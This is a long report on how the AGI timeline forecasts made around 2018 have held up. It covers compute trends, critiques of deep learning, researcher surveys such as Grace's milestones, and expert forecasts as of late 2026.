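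Kurzweil also told Ford that AI experts now expected human-level AI in about 20 to 30 years, only slightly later than he did. That was roughly true of people at AGI conferences, but the mainstream researchers in Grace's 2016 survey gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2061, and Ford's own interviewees expected it later still. Kurzweil remembered the consensus at the 2006 Dartmouth anniversary as about 50 years, although 82% of the votes there were for more than 50 years or never.

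### The computing trend

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) provided the best evidence for rapid growth. It estimated how much computing researchers had used to train well-known AI systems, measured in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that does a million billion operations a second for a day. The 2012 image classifier AlexNet trained for five or six days on two graphics processors, each capable of 1.58 trillion operations a second. OpenAI assumed that the program used a third of that capacity, so its training took about 0.006 petaflop/s-days. AlphaGo Zero, in 2017, took about 1,860.

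The computing used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold. It had doubled every 3.5 months, according to the original wording of OpenAI's page, which AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* preserves. Later versions of the page give 3.4 months. If computing had doubled every 18 months, a common version of Moore's law, it would have grown only 12-fold. Most of the growth came from paying for more chips and using them at once, and chips can't get faster quickly enough to make up for budgets that stop rising.

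In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) estimated when the trend in AI computing would reach the amount needed to simulate a human brain for 18 years, the length of a childhood. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary enormously, but his median gives about 7 million petaflop/s-days. That was nearly 3,800 times the total used to train AlphaGo Zero, or about 12 more doublings, which would take 3.5 years if the trend held. If scale was enough, and if researchers had a learning algorithm as efficient as a child's, AGI might be possible in the early 2020s.

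The largest AI experiments would soon become too expensive to keep growing. Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million and expected the cost of the largest experiment to rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. At that rate, it would reach $20 billion, about the annual research budget of Amazon or Google, in roughly four years. A government willing to spend 1% of US national income could sustain the trend for another year or so. Much cheaper chips might extend it to ten years in total.

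Carey's calculation also gives a good reason not to rely on computing power alone. On the lowest estimate of the brain's power, simulating a childhood would take only 200 petaflop/s-days. AlphaGo Zero had already used nine times that amount and could only play Go, so either the estimate was far too low or the algorithm mattered a great deal.

The trend didn't continue at that speed. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* (2021) argued that the trend had ended almost as soon as OpenAI published it, and that compute for the largest training runs had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, instead of about ten times. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) estimated a doubling time of about six months since the early 2010s. At that rate, Carey's 12 doublings would take six years. Growth was still much faster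 than before 2010, when compute doubled about every 20 months.

### Marcus's ten limits

In January 2018 the psychologist Gary Marcus published the most detailed case that scale would not be enough. Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, accepted that the method was excellent at sorting things into categories when it had plenty of examples. He then listed ten limits:

| Limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Needs a lot of data | People can learn "schmister", a sister aged between 10 and 21, from one definition |
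| Transfers poorly | A program that had mastered the game Breakout failed when researchers changed the height of the paddle |
| Ignores hierarchy | A network treats a sentence as a string of words, even when one clause sits inside another |
| Draws few inferences | "John promised Mary to leave" and "John promised to leave Mary" mean different things |
| Is opaque | Engineers can't say what a network's millions of numbers represent |
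| Uses little prior knowledge | A network that learned how towers of blocks fall started without Newton's laws |
| Confuses cause with correlation | Children's height and vocabulary increase together, but neither causes the other |
| Assumes a stable world | Google's flu forecasts missed the peak of the 2013 season |
| Is easily fooled | A network took a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle |
| Is hard to engineer with | Good performance in one setting guarantees nothing in another |

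Marcus thought most of these problems had the same cause, which he illustrated with an experiment from 1997. He trained small networks to copy a number from input to output. The numbers were written in binary, where 14 is 1110 and 15 is 1111, and all the training examples were even. The networks learned to copy even numbers, including some they had never seen. But when he gave them 15, they answered 14.

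Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the networks had never needed to produce a 1 in the last place. They could fill in gaps between their examples but couldn't go beyond them. Adding more units or layers didn't help.

This example is a slightly unfair test, because "copy the number" and "copy everything except the last digit, which is always 0" fit the training examples equally well. People choose the first rule because it is simpler and because they have copied things before. The experiment therefore shows that a network with no background knowledge can learn a rule that people would find absurd, but not what a network would do after training on nearly everything people have written, when far fewer questions fall outside its training data.

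Marcus wanted hybrid AI, which would use deep learning for perception and symbols for reasoning. A symbolic equation such as f = ma works for any numbers, including ones nobody has tried. Kurzweil took the opposite view in his interview with Ford. He argued that a network can behave like a set of rules when its confidence is high enough, but a set of rules can't behave like a network. He cited Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand, which he said had so many rules that correcting one mistake caused three others.

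The Verge reported that, in Ford's interviews, people who had built their careers on deep learning tended to expect neural networks to lead to AGI, while people from other parts of AI thought AGI would need something more. Both groups had expertise, but each was also predicting success for its own methods.

### Brooks on hands and history

Brooks was pessimistic for a different reason, which came from building robots. He told Ford that a person holding a cheap plastic grabber, the toy with a handle at one end and a claw at the other, can manipulate objects better than any robot could. Robots therefore lack more than a better claw. He had recently assembled some IKEA furniture, which he reckoned took about 200 different dexterous actions. He thought his company's robots might manage a crude version of one of them, given months of work and a carefully arranged room.

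Brooks also thought people confused different kinds of progress. In *My Dated Predictions* (2018), he wrote that people tend to underestimate how long a technology takes to spread after somebody has demonstrated it. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), he said people wrongly assume that research, hype, deployment and economic change move at the same speed.

This is a good argument about when AI will change the economy, but it can't justify a date of 2200 for AGI, because Ford asked when human-level AI would exist, not when most companies would be using it. Brooks's date has to rest on his claims about hands, memory and awareness, and the claim about hands doesn't count if AGI is defined only by cognitive tasks.

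His remaining argument was that researchers had worked for decades on machines with a continuing existence and had made little progress. He told Ford that some things "just take hundreds of years". Even if he was right about the past, far more people and money were going into AI in 2018 than in most of those decades, so the old pace was a doubtful guide to future progress.

### Breakthroughs have no timetable

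Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, thought many of the building blocks of AGI had existed for decades. He named two that were missing. One was the ability to turn language into knowledge, so that a machine could read a chemistry textbook and then solve exam problems for the right reasons. The other was planning over long periods. AlphaZero could look 20 or 30 moves ahead, but typing a paragraph takes tens of millions of muscle signals. People manage by planning in large steps, such as "fly to Paris tomorrow", and filling in the details later. Nobody knew how a machine could invent such steps.

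Russell told Ford that these breakthroughs had "nothing to do with bigger datasets or faster machines", so nobody could predict their timing from a trend. He gave an example from physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, said that nobody would ever get useful energy from atoms. Leo Szilard read the speech the next morning, was annoyed by it and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, by Russell's count about 16 hours after Rutherford had spoken.

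The story shows that an expert's "never" can be badly wrong, but Szilard had only an idea. He didn't know which element would work until other scientists discovered fission in 1938, and the first reactor ran in 1942, nine years after the "never". People also remember Szilard because he succeeded, and they don't tell similar stories about the many problems that stayed unsolved.

When Ford pressed him, Russell said he expected AGI within his children's lifetime. He compared the missing ideas to a dozen conceptual breakthroughs from the previous 60 years of AI. That is an average of one every five years, so the forecast depends heavily on how many are still missing. If breakthroughs arrive at random at that rate and two are missing, the wait averages ten years, with a 90% chance of falling between about 2 and 24 years. If ten are missing, the average is 50 years and the 90% range is about 27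 to 79.

Two researchers could agree about the pace of discovery and still give dates 40 years apart if they disagreed about how many ideas were missing. This probably explains a good deal of the spread in the guesses Ford collected, although his interviewees didn't say how many ideas they thought were missing.

### Scale or new ideas?

Scaling up deep learning has achieved much more since 2018 than its critics expected. Large language models still use deep learning, but with far more text and computing power. Russell's chemistry test is a fair example, because current models can solve doctoral-level science problems and show their reasoning. Larger datasets and faster machines contributed greatly to that ability.

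But modern language models also depend on a new idea, the transformer, a network design that lets a model relate each word in a passage to every other word. Google researchers published it in June 2017, in *Attention Is All You Need*. So one of the most important missing ideas already existed when Ford began his interviews, though hardly anyone outside language research had noticed. Goertzel was right that some of the core algorithms were available, but progress came mostly from enlarging one of them rather than connecting many.

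Brooks told Ford that something other than deep learning would be the exciting method within ten years. In January 2026 he counted language models as the new development he had expected, though he admitted he'd had no idea what it would be. That is generous to his forecast, because his 2018 list of predictions specified a "next big thing" beyond deep learning, and language models are deep learning.

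Marcus had not changed his mind by February 2025. *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025) argued that companies had invested about half a trillion dollars in a premise he had long thought unlikely to succeed, and that "pure scaling has failed to produce AGI". This was true in a narrow sense, but the leading laboratories were by then no longer relying on pure scaling. They were also using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering.

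Whether Marcus was right about hybrids depends on what counts as one. Language models now use other programs to make up for their weaknesses, as Musser reported in September 2026. A model that writes a short program to do a calculation is using symbols the way Marcus recommended, and so is one that submits a proof to a logic-based checker. But the network learned to use ordinary software, much as a person does, without engineers having to build logic into it. This supports Marcus's claim that symbols are useful and counts against his view that networks would make little progress on language and common sense without them.

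### What became of the missing abilities

The people Ford interviewed mostly agreed on what AI couldn't do, even when they disagreed about how to fix it. The Verge singled out transfer learning and learning without human labels. Others mentioned common sense, planning, continual learning and learning from few examples.

Transfer has improved greatly. The Breakout program failed when its paddle moved, whereas GPT-6 Astra got a nearly perfect score on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep its reasoning. In 2018 Marcus had set a harder test, in which learning one game makes a system better at another. ARC-AGI-3 tests this between levels of a game but not between games. Skill also doesn't always carry over to ordinary work. Astra failed most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

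Learning without labels was the clearest success. The pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun were already recommending it in 2018. In LeCun's version, as Marcus described it, a system learns by predicting the next frame of a video, so it needs no human labels. Marcus saw "no advance there towards open-ended inference". Language models learn in much the same way, by predicting the next word, and they routinely draw such inferences, though their developers still use human feedback and problems with known answers later in training. Marcus was also interested in how children set themselves tasks, as when his daughter decided to climb through the back of a chair. There is much less evidence that AI systems can choose worthwhile goals of their own.

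Marcus illustrated common sense with questions that he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had devised, such as whether a polyester shirt would do as a salad ingredient, or whether pushing a pin into a carrot leaves a hole in the carrot or in the pin. As far as he knew, nobody had even tried to answer such questions with deep learning. Current language models answer them easily. These particular questions have been online for years, but the models also handle new ones. In Hendrycks and colleagues' assessment, GPT-5 came close to full marks for general knowledge, which includes common sense, although it got no credit for adapting to unstated rules.

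Common sense on the road is harder to judge. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, driverless Waymo taxis stopped at dark traffic lights and blocked junctions. Most human drivers know to treat a dark light as a stop sign. Waymo said that its software could also apply this rule, and that its taxis got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sometimes requested human confirmation, and the requests piled up. In his January scorecard, Brooks concluded that Waymo had too few people to answer them. The blockages were therefore due at least as much to the taxis' caution as to any lack of understanding.

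Computers have become much better at planning. The best score on the Remote Labor Index has risen sixteenfold, which is good evidence of progress because many of its freelance projects require a long series of decisions. OpenAI's agents also divided up the work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which took far more than AlphaZero's 20 or 30 steps. But the best agent still failed more than half of the index's projects, so long plans remain unreliable.

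Robots are further behind. Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, reported that nobody had shown a robot that could dependably help an elderly person with even one task, such as getting out of bed or washing. He also said no laboratory had demonstrated a robot that could find its way around almost any cluttered American home. Physical Intelligence's robots made progress in 2025 by tidying kitchens and bedrooms in unfamiliar homes, but they didn't have to climb stairs or lift anyone out of bed. Brooks runs a robotics company, so he knows the difficulties well but also has an interest in criticising competitors.

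Continual learning remains the biggest gap. Brooks called the AI of 2018 an "idiot savant living in a sea of now", because no program built up experience from one day to the next. Hava Siegelmann of DARPA, the US military's research agency, was more hopeful in Prague, where she thought this kind of learning could come fairly soon because it had a clear goal and a way to measure progress. Seven years later GPT-5 still couldn't store new memories, because language models normally stop changing when their training ends. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores show how much notes and preserved reasoning can make up for this within one task. The scores are weaker evidence about jobs, where employees improve over months without rereading everything that has happened since their first day.

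Once trained, current models can learn some things from little data, but training them takes an enormous amount. A current model can use "schmister" correctly after reading Marcus's one-sentence definition. At its best, Astra also needed fewer actions than the human baseline on nearly all of ARC-AGI-3, so it can learn a new game very efficiently. But a child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, while Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly 100,000 times as much language.

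The comparison leaves out everything a child sees and touches, and whatever evolution has built into the brain. Even so, no current model comes close to the system Joscha Bach described to Musser, which would be more compact than a person, have read far less and still learn and reason better. But millions of people can use a model that a company has trained only once, so inefficient learning is a much smaller obstacle for useful AI than it would be for a child.

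## How have the forecasts of 2018 held up?

Most of the 2018 forecasts for AGI itself can't be checked yet because their dates are after 2030. Forecasts for particular abilities are easier to check. Researchers were roughly right about everyday language work, decades too cautious about mathematics, and too optimistic about robots. Since 2022, they have moved their forecasts for human-level AI to much earlier dates.

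### Grace's milestones

The 2016 survey behind *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* covered 32 narrow milestones and four occupations. Each published date is the year by which the event was given a 50% chance of happening, so if the forecasts were good, about half of the events should happen before their dates. A pattern of early or late arrivals can be informative, but a single one proves little.

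| Milestone | 50% year | How AI has done |
|---|---|---|
| Poker good enough to win the World Series | 2020 | About on time |
| Folding laundry like a shop worker | 2022 | Late |
| Translation | 2024 | About on time |
| Assembling any LEGO set | 2024 | Apparently late |
| High-school history essay | 2026 | About three years early |
| Truck driver | 2027 | Undecided |
| Retail salesperson | 2031 | Undecided |
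| *New York Times* bestseller | 2049 | Undecided |
| Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | At least 24 years early |
| Surgeon | 2053 | Undecided |
| Publishable mathematics research | 2059 | Proofs about 33 years early, choice of theorems undecided |

For translation, the standard was modest. A machine had to do about as well as someone fluent in both languages but unskilled at translating, for most kinds of text and most popular languages, including difficult ones such as Czech, Chinese and Arabic. Microsoft's system had already matched professionals on Chinese news sentences in 2018, and by 2024 general language models could translate letters, manuals and stories fluently between the major languages. AI very probably reached this milestone by the predicted year, though the evidence is indirect because researchers usually compare machines with professionals rather than untrained bilinguals.

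The essay had to earn high grades in a history class, on a question such as how whaling affected the industrial revolution, and pass plagiarism detectors. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had earned the top mark on the Advanced Placement US history exam, a test for American high-school students that includes essays. Plagiarism detectors look for passages copied from existing texts, and language models mostly write new ones. The survey didn't mention the separate tools that try to detect AI writing.

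The forecasts for truck drivers, shop workers and surgeons are harder to meet, because machines must be able to do the whole job better and more cheaply than people. In spring 2025 the American company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with no driver, then put an observer back in the cab at the truck maker's request. That was good progress on the easiest part of the job. Drivers also secure loads, reverse into cramped yards and cope with snow, so AI seems more likely than not to miss the forecast date of 2027.

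Retail work is harder to judge. A language model can already answer customers' questions about a product, often better than a new employee could. But when Anthropic let a version of Claude run a small shop in its office for about a month in 2025, the shop lost money, partly because Claude gave discounts too readily. Models have improved a lot since then. Physical work, such as stocking shelves and tidying up after customers, is probably the bigger obstacle.

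The laundry milestone was a robot that folds clothes as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee. Robots have folded laundry in demonstrations, but more slowly than people. In 2023, a year after the predicted date, researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues still expected the milestone to become feasible within the next ten years.

The bestseller milestone requires a novel or short story good enough to make the *New York Times* list. In *AI #196*, the Thanksgiving 2026 issue of a weekly newsletter, Zvi still described AI as "remarkably bad" at writing. The list is also an imperfect test of quality, because sales depend on publicity too. A celebrity could probably get a mediocre AI-written novel onto the list, and a good one might sell only 300 copies if its author were unknown.

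Surgery is the furthest from being automated. In 2025 a robot trained at Johns Hopkins University clipped and cut the ducts and arteries of eight pig gallbladders without human help. The organs were outside the body, so the robot didn't have to handle a breathing or bleeding patient. A surgeon must also decide whether to operate. The forecast has 27 years left to run, and nothing so far suggests that it was badly wrong.

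The researchers' forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. They gave even odds that AI would match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very difficult contest for undergraduates, by 2050. Models that solve research-level problems have clearly passed that standard. The research milestone was to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems worthy of top journals, "including generating the theorems to prove". OpenAI's hundreds of solutions and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis satisfy most of this, but people had posed those problems. It is much less clear whether AI can also choose worthwhile theorems.

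For 20 of the 32 milestones, the date by which researchers gave a 50% chance of success fell within ten years of the survey, and all of those dates have now passed. Only two of the 20, laundry and LEGO, need a robot. Current systems can do most of the other 18, including transcribing noisy speech, writing simple Python programs and answering factual questions from the internet. A few are hard to judge. For example, DeepMind's StarCraft program reached the top league in 2019 but did not clearly match the very best players. Overall, the forecasts were about as accurate as the researchers' stated odds implied, but AI tended to reach on-screen milestones earlier than forecast and physical ones later.

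### Forty per cent of paid tasks

In a 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the median respondent thought AI would be able to do 40% of paid tasks in five years. The five years ended in summer 2023, a few months after GPT-4 came out, and nobody can say with much confidence whether the forecast was right.

The first difficulty is that nobody has a list of all the tasks people are paid to do. If each distinct task counts once, tuning a harpsichord counts as much as answering email. Weighting tasks by hours worked would give a very different percentage. Nobody measured the respondents' starting figure, 21.5% in 2018, so it is just as uncertain.

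The word "feasible" causes a separate problem, because a task can be feasible to automate long before anyone automates it. For the milestones in their later surveys, Grace's team defined a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. But the laboratory may never run the experiment that would show this. Employment figures don't help much, because a firm may keep people on for legal reasons or because it hasn't yet changed how it works.

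Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* calls this delay the "diffusion gap". It gives a 50% chance that less than ten years will pass between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. If that is right, someone looking only at workplaces could notice a decade late that a forecast had come true.

In March 2023, researchers at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania estimated that access to a language model would let American workers do about 15% of their tasks much faster at the same quality. Adding software built around the models raised the estimate to between 47% and 56%. Speeding up a task is easier than doing it without a person, so 40% full automation was probably too optimistic for 2023.

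The best agent completed only 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index in October 2025, which seems to support that conclusion. But each project contains many tasks, so the index could be consistent with AI doing a large share of individual tasks. Suppose each project has ten steps, an agent must get all ten right, and its chances on each step are independent. An agent that succeeds on 69% of steps would finish about 2.5% of projects, and one that succeeds on 91.5% would finish about 41%, close to the best score in November 2026. The index also covers only work that people can do remotely.

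### Guesses with a date on them

Ben Goertzel's joke date for human-level AI, 8 December 2026, is almost here. He said in September that GPT-6 Astra lacked a creative spark, so he presumably doesn't expect the date to prove right. His serious forecast in 2018 was less than ten years, which runs until 2028. Marek Rosa's guess of ten years and the most popular answer in the Prague poll, five to ten years, also run until 2028.

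Robitzski recorded two more guesses from Prague. Ryota Kanai, head of the Japanese company Araya, guessed 2030. Pavel Kordik of the Czech Technical University said human-level AI was hard to define and "might come in five years or later", which no outcome could contradict. Ray Kurzweil's date of 2029 is still three years away, and his hours-long Turing test is much harder than the short chats in which GPT-4.5 fooled most judges.

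The American public's combined forecast of a 50% chance by 2026 looks too early even by the survey's fairly undemanding definition, because the best agents still fail most freelance projects. None of the 80 AI researchers who answered Oren Etzioni's March 2016 poll expected superintelligence within ten years, and they were right.

Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2022, and Grace's respondents gave a 10% chance of HLMI, more strictly defined, by 2025. HLMI did not arrive by either date, an outcome both groups had considered 90% likely.

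### How researchers moved their dates

In 2019 Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 people who had answered Grace's survey three years earlier, the first time anyone had asked the same researchers for a second AI forecast. The team could match only 49 people's answers across the two surveys. Those 49 people's combined forecast had given HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2062, and in 2019 that date moved to 2076. With so few people, the 14-year change could easily be chance.

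The main 2019 survey used a new sample of 296 researchers and an easier target, machines that can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The researchers' combined forecast was 2060, almost the same as Grace's result. They had noticed that language models were improving, since they expected an AI-written bestseller by 2034, compared with 2059 in Zhang's team's recalculation of the 2016 answers. But they apparently didn't think this improvement brought human-level AI any closer.

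AI Impacts has since repeated its survey three times, with the same two questions:

| Survey | 50% year for HLMI | 50% year for full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

(Grace and colleagues' later paper gives 2136 for the 2016 survey, two years earlier than the original figure of 122 years implies.)

The big change came between summer 2022 and October 2023. In that period, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and more than a thousand technologists signed a letter calling for a pause in AI development. Some of the researchers presumably learned something about AI from ChatGPT, and some may have been responding to the mood.

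Grace and colleagues report that the expected date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) came forward by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, while the dates for 32 narrow tasks came forward by only one year on average, and 11 of them moved later. Part of this difference arises because tasks already expected within a decade can't come forward by 13 years. But 15 of the 18 tasks they compared with the 2016 survey had moved later since then, even though HLMI had moved earlier.

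The fitted curves probably explain part of this. Each survey's curves start at zero on the day of that survey, so a task that AI can already do still gets a future date in every new survey.

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the results of the survey that AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The team sent 19,874 invitations, received replies to about 10% and analysed 1,580 of those replies. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which the team drew its list. The answers also predate nearly all the progress in mathematics and freelance work.

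A newer poll suggests that opinion has moved further. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in early October. Of these, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, 19.4% expected it in three to five years and 3.9% thought it would never arrive. The median answer was therefore three to five years. The poll was small, and it defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. That definition is much easier to meet than Grace's. Slightly more than half of the respondents thought AGI still needed a fundamental breakthrough.

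### What forecasters expect now

The shortest prominent forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define this as a system that a company would rather have than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, by which they mean that it could automate all white-collar work.

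The main evidence Lifland and colleagues used was a report by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI sped up progress 1.7-fold. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

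They then extended the trend in several ways. A straight-line projection of "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments, gave the summer of 2027 for the AI researcher. A projection of how much staff say AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to the runs that matched METR's figure, gave an earlier date, February 2027, because it also includes the effect of AI speeding up later research. The dates are close together, but most of them depend in some way on the same acceleration at one company. If METR's estimate is too high, several of the methods will be wrong.

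Outsiders can't check that estimate very well. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which then redacted the most important evidence as commercially sensitive. METR's figure also concerns well-specified tasks, which may not be typical of research.

The group's dates have changed quickly. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had moved only slightly earlier. Three months later, according to Zvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher had fallen from about 2030 to 2027. Zvi thinks the direction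 is right but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 a little below 50%, and would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028.

Shane Legg forecasts a less demanding "minimal AGI", which The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes as an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. "Full AGI" would cover the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories and symphonies, and would follow three to six years later. Legg would accept that a system had reached minimal AGI if it passed tests of all the typical tasks and teams of people then searched for months without finding a weakness.

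In September 2026 Legg said it was too early to declare that AGI had arrived and that he was still comfortable with 50%, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. Inc. Russia reports that he had raised the figure to 65% by late November, after two weeks that included the Riemann proof.

Demis Hassabis has shortened his forecast faster. In January 2026 he said AGI was five to ten years away, in May he said about 2030, and in October he told an interviewer two to three years. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) quotes him as "updating nearer and nearer". He defines AGI as having the full range of human cognitive abilities, which is closer to Legg's full AGI than to the minimal kind. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) notes that he has admitted using urgent language partly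 to make governments and the public take AGI seriously, so his public statements may not be pure forecasts.

Goertzel's forecasts have been steadier. Futurism's *Matter of Time* reports that in 2024 he thought human-level AGI was plausible within three to eight years, and in January 2026 he guessed it would arrive in 2027 or 2028. Both are compatible with what he said in Prague.

| Forecaster | Event | Date |
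|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI preferable to the best human research team | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Legg | Typical human cognitive tasks | 65% before 2028 |
| Goertzel | Human-level AGI | 2027 or 2028 |
| Hassabis | Full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Astral Codex Ten | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 50% by 2034 |
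| AI Impacts survey, 2024 | HLMI | 50% by 2042 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2024 | Full automation of labour | 50% by 2098 |

These forecasts conflict less than their dates suggest. HLMI also covers physical work and cost, so someone could consistently expect Legg's minimal AGI in 2027 and HLMI in 2042. The forecasts by Hassabis and Lifland's group are harder to reconcile. If there is an even chance that AI will beat top experts at nearly everything before 2028, Hassabis's date for AI that only matches people is too late.

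Part of that disagreement is about whether AI that does research will speed up the development of better AI, as Lifland and colleagues expect. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, the median researcher gave roughly even odds to the related argument that, once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years.

### Those who still expect a long wait

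Gary Marcus thinks there will be no AGI this decade. In May, Demis Hassabis brought forward his predicted date for AGI. Shortly afterwards, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* that he agreed instead with what Hassabis had said in January. Hassabis had said then that AGI must be able to propose a breakthrough conjecture or a new theory of physics, start a new genre of art and control a body as well as an athlete does, and that current systems were nowhere near this, however many mathematical problems they solved.

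Progress in mathematics since May weakens the argument somewhat, but there has been much less progress on inventing the questions or mastering the physical world. His complaint about consistency is also fair. Hassabis cut several years from his forecast within months, yet in April he still listed continual learning, memory and reliable reasoning among the missing abilities.

Rodney Brooks, who gave Martin Ford the year 2200 as his forecast for AGI, has kept his doubts too. In his dated predictions of January 2018, he said he would not live to see a robot that understands its own existence, or that of people, as a six-year-old does. His main reason for doubt is that it is hard to give robots capable hands, which fits the late arrival of the laundry and LEGO milestones.

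Other people expect a long wait for economic reasons. Astral Codex Ten gives a 25% chance that AGI will arrive after 2045. It mentions that computing power may run short from about 2028 and that notes and other workarounds may never fully replace real memory. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) put the central estimates of prediction markets and computing-based models in the 2030s, but it appeared in April, before much of this year's evidence.

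### How far to trust expert forecasts

Grace and her co-authors asked in 2017 how reliable the researchers' forecasts were. They cited research in which experts predicted political events less accurately than crude statistical extrapolation did, but noted that technical progress is often more regular than politics. They suggested judging the researchers' reliability by the milestones forecast for the next decade. The researchers as a group did reasonably well on those milestones.

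Short-range forecasts have done well too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for benchmarks related to AI research was mostly on target after a year. The same forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue growth and overestimated how much the public would care about AI, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. A benchmark has a known starting score and a fixed scale, which makes it much easier to predict than AGI.

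Correct forecasts of narrow milestones are weak evidence that the same forecasters are right about AGI. The Asian and North American graduates in Grace's survey agreed about truck driving but were 44 years apart on HLMI. If a driverless truck meets the standard in 2027, both groups will have been right about trucks, but at least one group's HLMI forecast will still be far off.

The researchers also misjudged the order of events. They expected laundry folding in about six years, publishable mathematics research in 43 and machines that can do everything (HLMI) in 45. On that view, a machine able to do research mathematics would be almost ready to do any job. AI now proves theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but robots still struggle to fold shirts as fast as a shop assistant. Because mathematics research came more than 30 years early without the other abilities HLMI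 requires, it would be a mistake to subtract those 30 years from the forecast date for HLMI.

The oldest poll has held up well. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked people at a lecture series at University College London when something like human-level machine intelligence would arrive. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that most said it would take 50 years or more. It had not arrived by 2022, so the majority was right to be cautious when some prominent researchers were promising much faster progress. But "50 years or more" has no upper limit, so that answer would be right whether AGI arrived in 2028 or 2300.

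Legg made a more specific forecast, even odds of AGI by 2028, which Futurism reports was already more than a decade old in 2023. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* quotes Hassabis calling their 2010 estimate of 20 years "pretty much on track". If minimal AGI does arrive by 2028, Legg will have done much better than the average researcher surveyed in 2016. Some of that could still be luck. Zhang and colleagues cite a count of about 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI made by 2018, and with that many, some are likely to be right by chance.
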